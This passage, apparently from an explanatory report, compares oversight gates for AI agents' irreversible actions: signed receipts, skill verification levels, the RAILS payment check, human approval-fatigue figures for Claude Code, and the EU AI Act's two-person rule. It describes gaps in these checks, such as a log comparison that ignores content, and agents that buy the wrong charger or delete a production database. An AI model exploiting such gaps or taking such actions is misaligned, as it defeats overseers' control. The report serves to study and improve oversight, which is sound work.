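- that it chose its sources without bias

The list of sources is optional, so a valid receipt can lead to "act" without identifying any evidence.

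A valid signature shows who issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the verdict is right. A working implementation from Krausz's company scored 57.6% in May 2026 on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checkers.

The format is also at an early stage. Krausz reports that a developer built a checker for the evidence rules from the draft's text, and that it gave the expected result on 40 of 44 test cases. Krausz attributes the other four to mistakes in the test cases. Such tests can show that different programs read the format the same way, but not that the format prevents wrong actions.

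### Asking a person about unverified skills

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) bases the decision to ask a person on how thoroughly someone has checked the agent's instructions. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for a job such as ordering office supplies. A signature shows who endorsed a skill, but not whether it behaves as described, so Metere treats every skill as untrusted until the operator gives it a higher verification level.

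| Level | What the level requires | What happens to irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing beyond a valid signature | Every one needs approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of permitted actions | Listed actions go ahead; others need approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents inclined to destructive actions | As for declared, and the session stops if the log doesn't match the changes made |
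| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill keeps to its list | As for tested; Metere describes this level as aspirational |

The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Approval requests go to a component that the operator configures. This component can ask a person, apply a written policy, consult a remote service or refuse every request. If it asks a person and gets no answer in time, it denies the request.

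Metere calls an action irreversible if the software cannot undo it alone. The charger order is therefore irreversible even with free cancellation, because the shop has to cooperate. A draft order in the company's own system is reversible. This definition is safer than relying on the shop's promise, but people receive more requests as a result.

For tested skills, the software compares the changes it observes with the actions the log records as approved and carried out. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every fault Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. Those faults were of the four kinds the comparison detects by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the program works.

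The comparison covers the type of action and its target, but not the content. A tested ordering skill with permission to pay the shop could buy the 65-watt charger without asking anyone, because the log would show an approved payment that did take place. Verifying a skill limits what the agent can do, but someone still has to check the claim behind each purchase.

Metere argues that people who have to approve every irreversible action will start approving without reading, and that verification levels prevent this by reducing the number of approval requests. The paper does not measure this effect, and Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the software the design is based on.

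### Checking a purchase before the payment is final

RAILS checks at a later point, after the agent has acted but before the payment becomes final. As de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe in *RAILS* (2026), a specification from their company Evolutionairy AI, the parties first sign an agreement. It defines what counts as success and sets the weakest kind of evidence they will accept. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are:

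1. the agent's own report
2. a report the agent has signed
3. a witness's signed statement, or a receipt from a disinterested outside system
4. a record certified by specially secured hardware
5. a mathematical proof

The two kinds of evidence in the third position have no ranking between them, because they establish different things.

Each verifier has to list the evidence it relied on. If any of that evidence is weaker than the agreed minimum, the verifier's vote doesn't count.

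In one example of how RAILS works, a user asks for a 100-watt charger costing no more than $60, and the agent buys a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop. The user had authorised the payment, and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, so neither the shop nor the payment network would notice an error. A model verifier passes the purchase, but its vote doesn't count because it relied on the agent's own report that the charger matched the request. A rule check compares the request with a third-party product specification and fails the purchase. RAILS then instructs the payment network to hold the payment and begin a reversal. If the payment has already become final, the instruction can only support a later claim.

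The example doesn't clearly follow the specification's default voting rule, a weighted majority. Another verifier passed the purchase because the payment and the shipment were in order. If its vote also counted towards whether the agent had met the request, equal weights would produce a tie. A designer should let one failed requirement block the payment regardless of the other votes.

When the verifiers can't reach the required confidence, RAILS passes the case to a human arbiter. The arbiter's vote must meet the same minimum standard of evidence, so a person who has seen only the agent's report can't settle the question. This rule makes sense for any deferral, because a person adds little by rereading the same inadequate record. They can help by obtaining evidence the gate lacked or by making a judgement that a program can't. If the dispute remains unresolved, the case closes as unverifiable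 and RAILS issues no payment instruction, so the agreement should specify who keeps the money.

RAILS also checks more when the risk is higher. A cheap, clearly defined task may need only one deterministic check, while checks on the riskiest tasks always include a human arbiter. Metere's levels account for the size of a payment only if the skill's list of permitted actions limits that size.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that RAILS never issues a payment instruction based on evidence below the agreed minimum. They acknowledge that this follows directly from how they define the voting rule. The proof doesn't guarantee that the verifiers interpret the evidence correctly, and an invented purchase can't show how often they would.

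### How well people review agents' requests

Zheng and colleagues' calculations for VP-CONTROL assumed that a person always decides safely. The evidence from coding agents suggests that people often don't.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a rate of 97% in August 2026.

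A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Measuring false approvals requires giving reviewers requests known to be dangerous. In one such test, reported by the software blog Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, people would let about nine of the 10 through and the classifier about one.

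People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because people missed about 83% even early in a session.

These figures are second-hand, and they favour a product that Anthropic sells. A fair comparison also needs each reviewer's false-rejection rate. Anthropic says auto mode, which replaces most requests with automated review, matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

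Poor information may explain many of the early misses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked the information needed for a good decision. Some reports had both problems. One request showed the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader can't tell from the request what will happen. Because the counts come from a collection of reports rather than a sample of sessions, they don't show how often review fails in ordinary use.

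*Let the Agent Do It?* found that only 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

### Asking fewer and better questions

A system can ask a person for approval less often by asking only when an action would leave a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several coding agents that do this, as well as tools that let the person edit an action before approving it. For the charger, a useful request would show the required and listed wattages, the price and the cancellation deadline, and let the person change the charger model.

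*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start and provide checkpoints so that people can undo mistakes. One of its hypotheses for future tests is that people review less closely as requests accumulate, and Hyrax reports figures that support this. Another is that showing people an action's effects leads to better decisions, not just more confidence.

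Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with about 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure shows that they engage with plans, but not that they detect dangerous ones.

Rules written in advance reduce requests too, but they may not fit a later situation. For example, a rule that allows any order under $60 would let the agent buy the wrong charger. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found this problem. They also found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't inspect.

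Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Supervising by interruption can work well when the agent edits a private copy for an hour, but it can't protect against an irreversible action that finishes within seconds, such as the database deletion at PocketOS.

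### A legal requirement for two people

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act in effect creates a fail-closed gate for remote biometric identification, for example when a system compares faces from a camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

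The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It also does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those that check a face against a passport.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to remote biometric identification.

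A second person adds little if the same blurred image misleads both people, as with model verifiers that share a source. Recital 73 of the Act allows the system's operator to be one of the two. An organisation could make the second check more independent by hiding the first person's decision from the second and giving them another photograph or a record of where the suspect was at the time.
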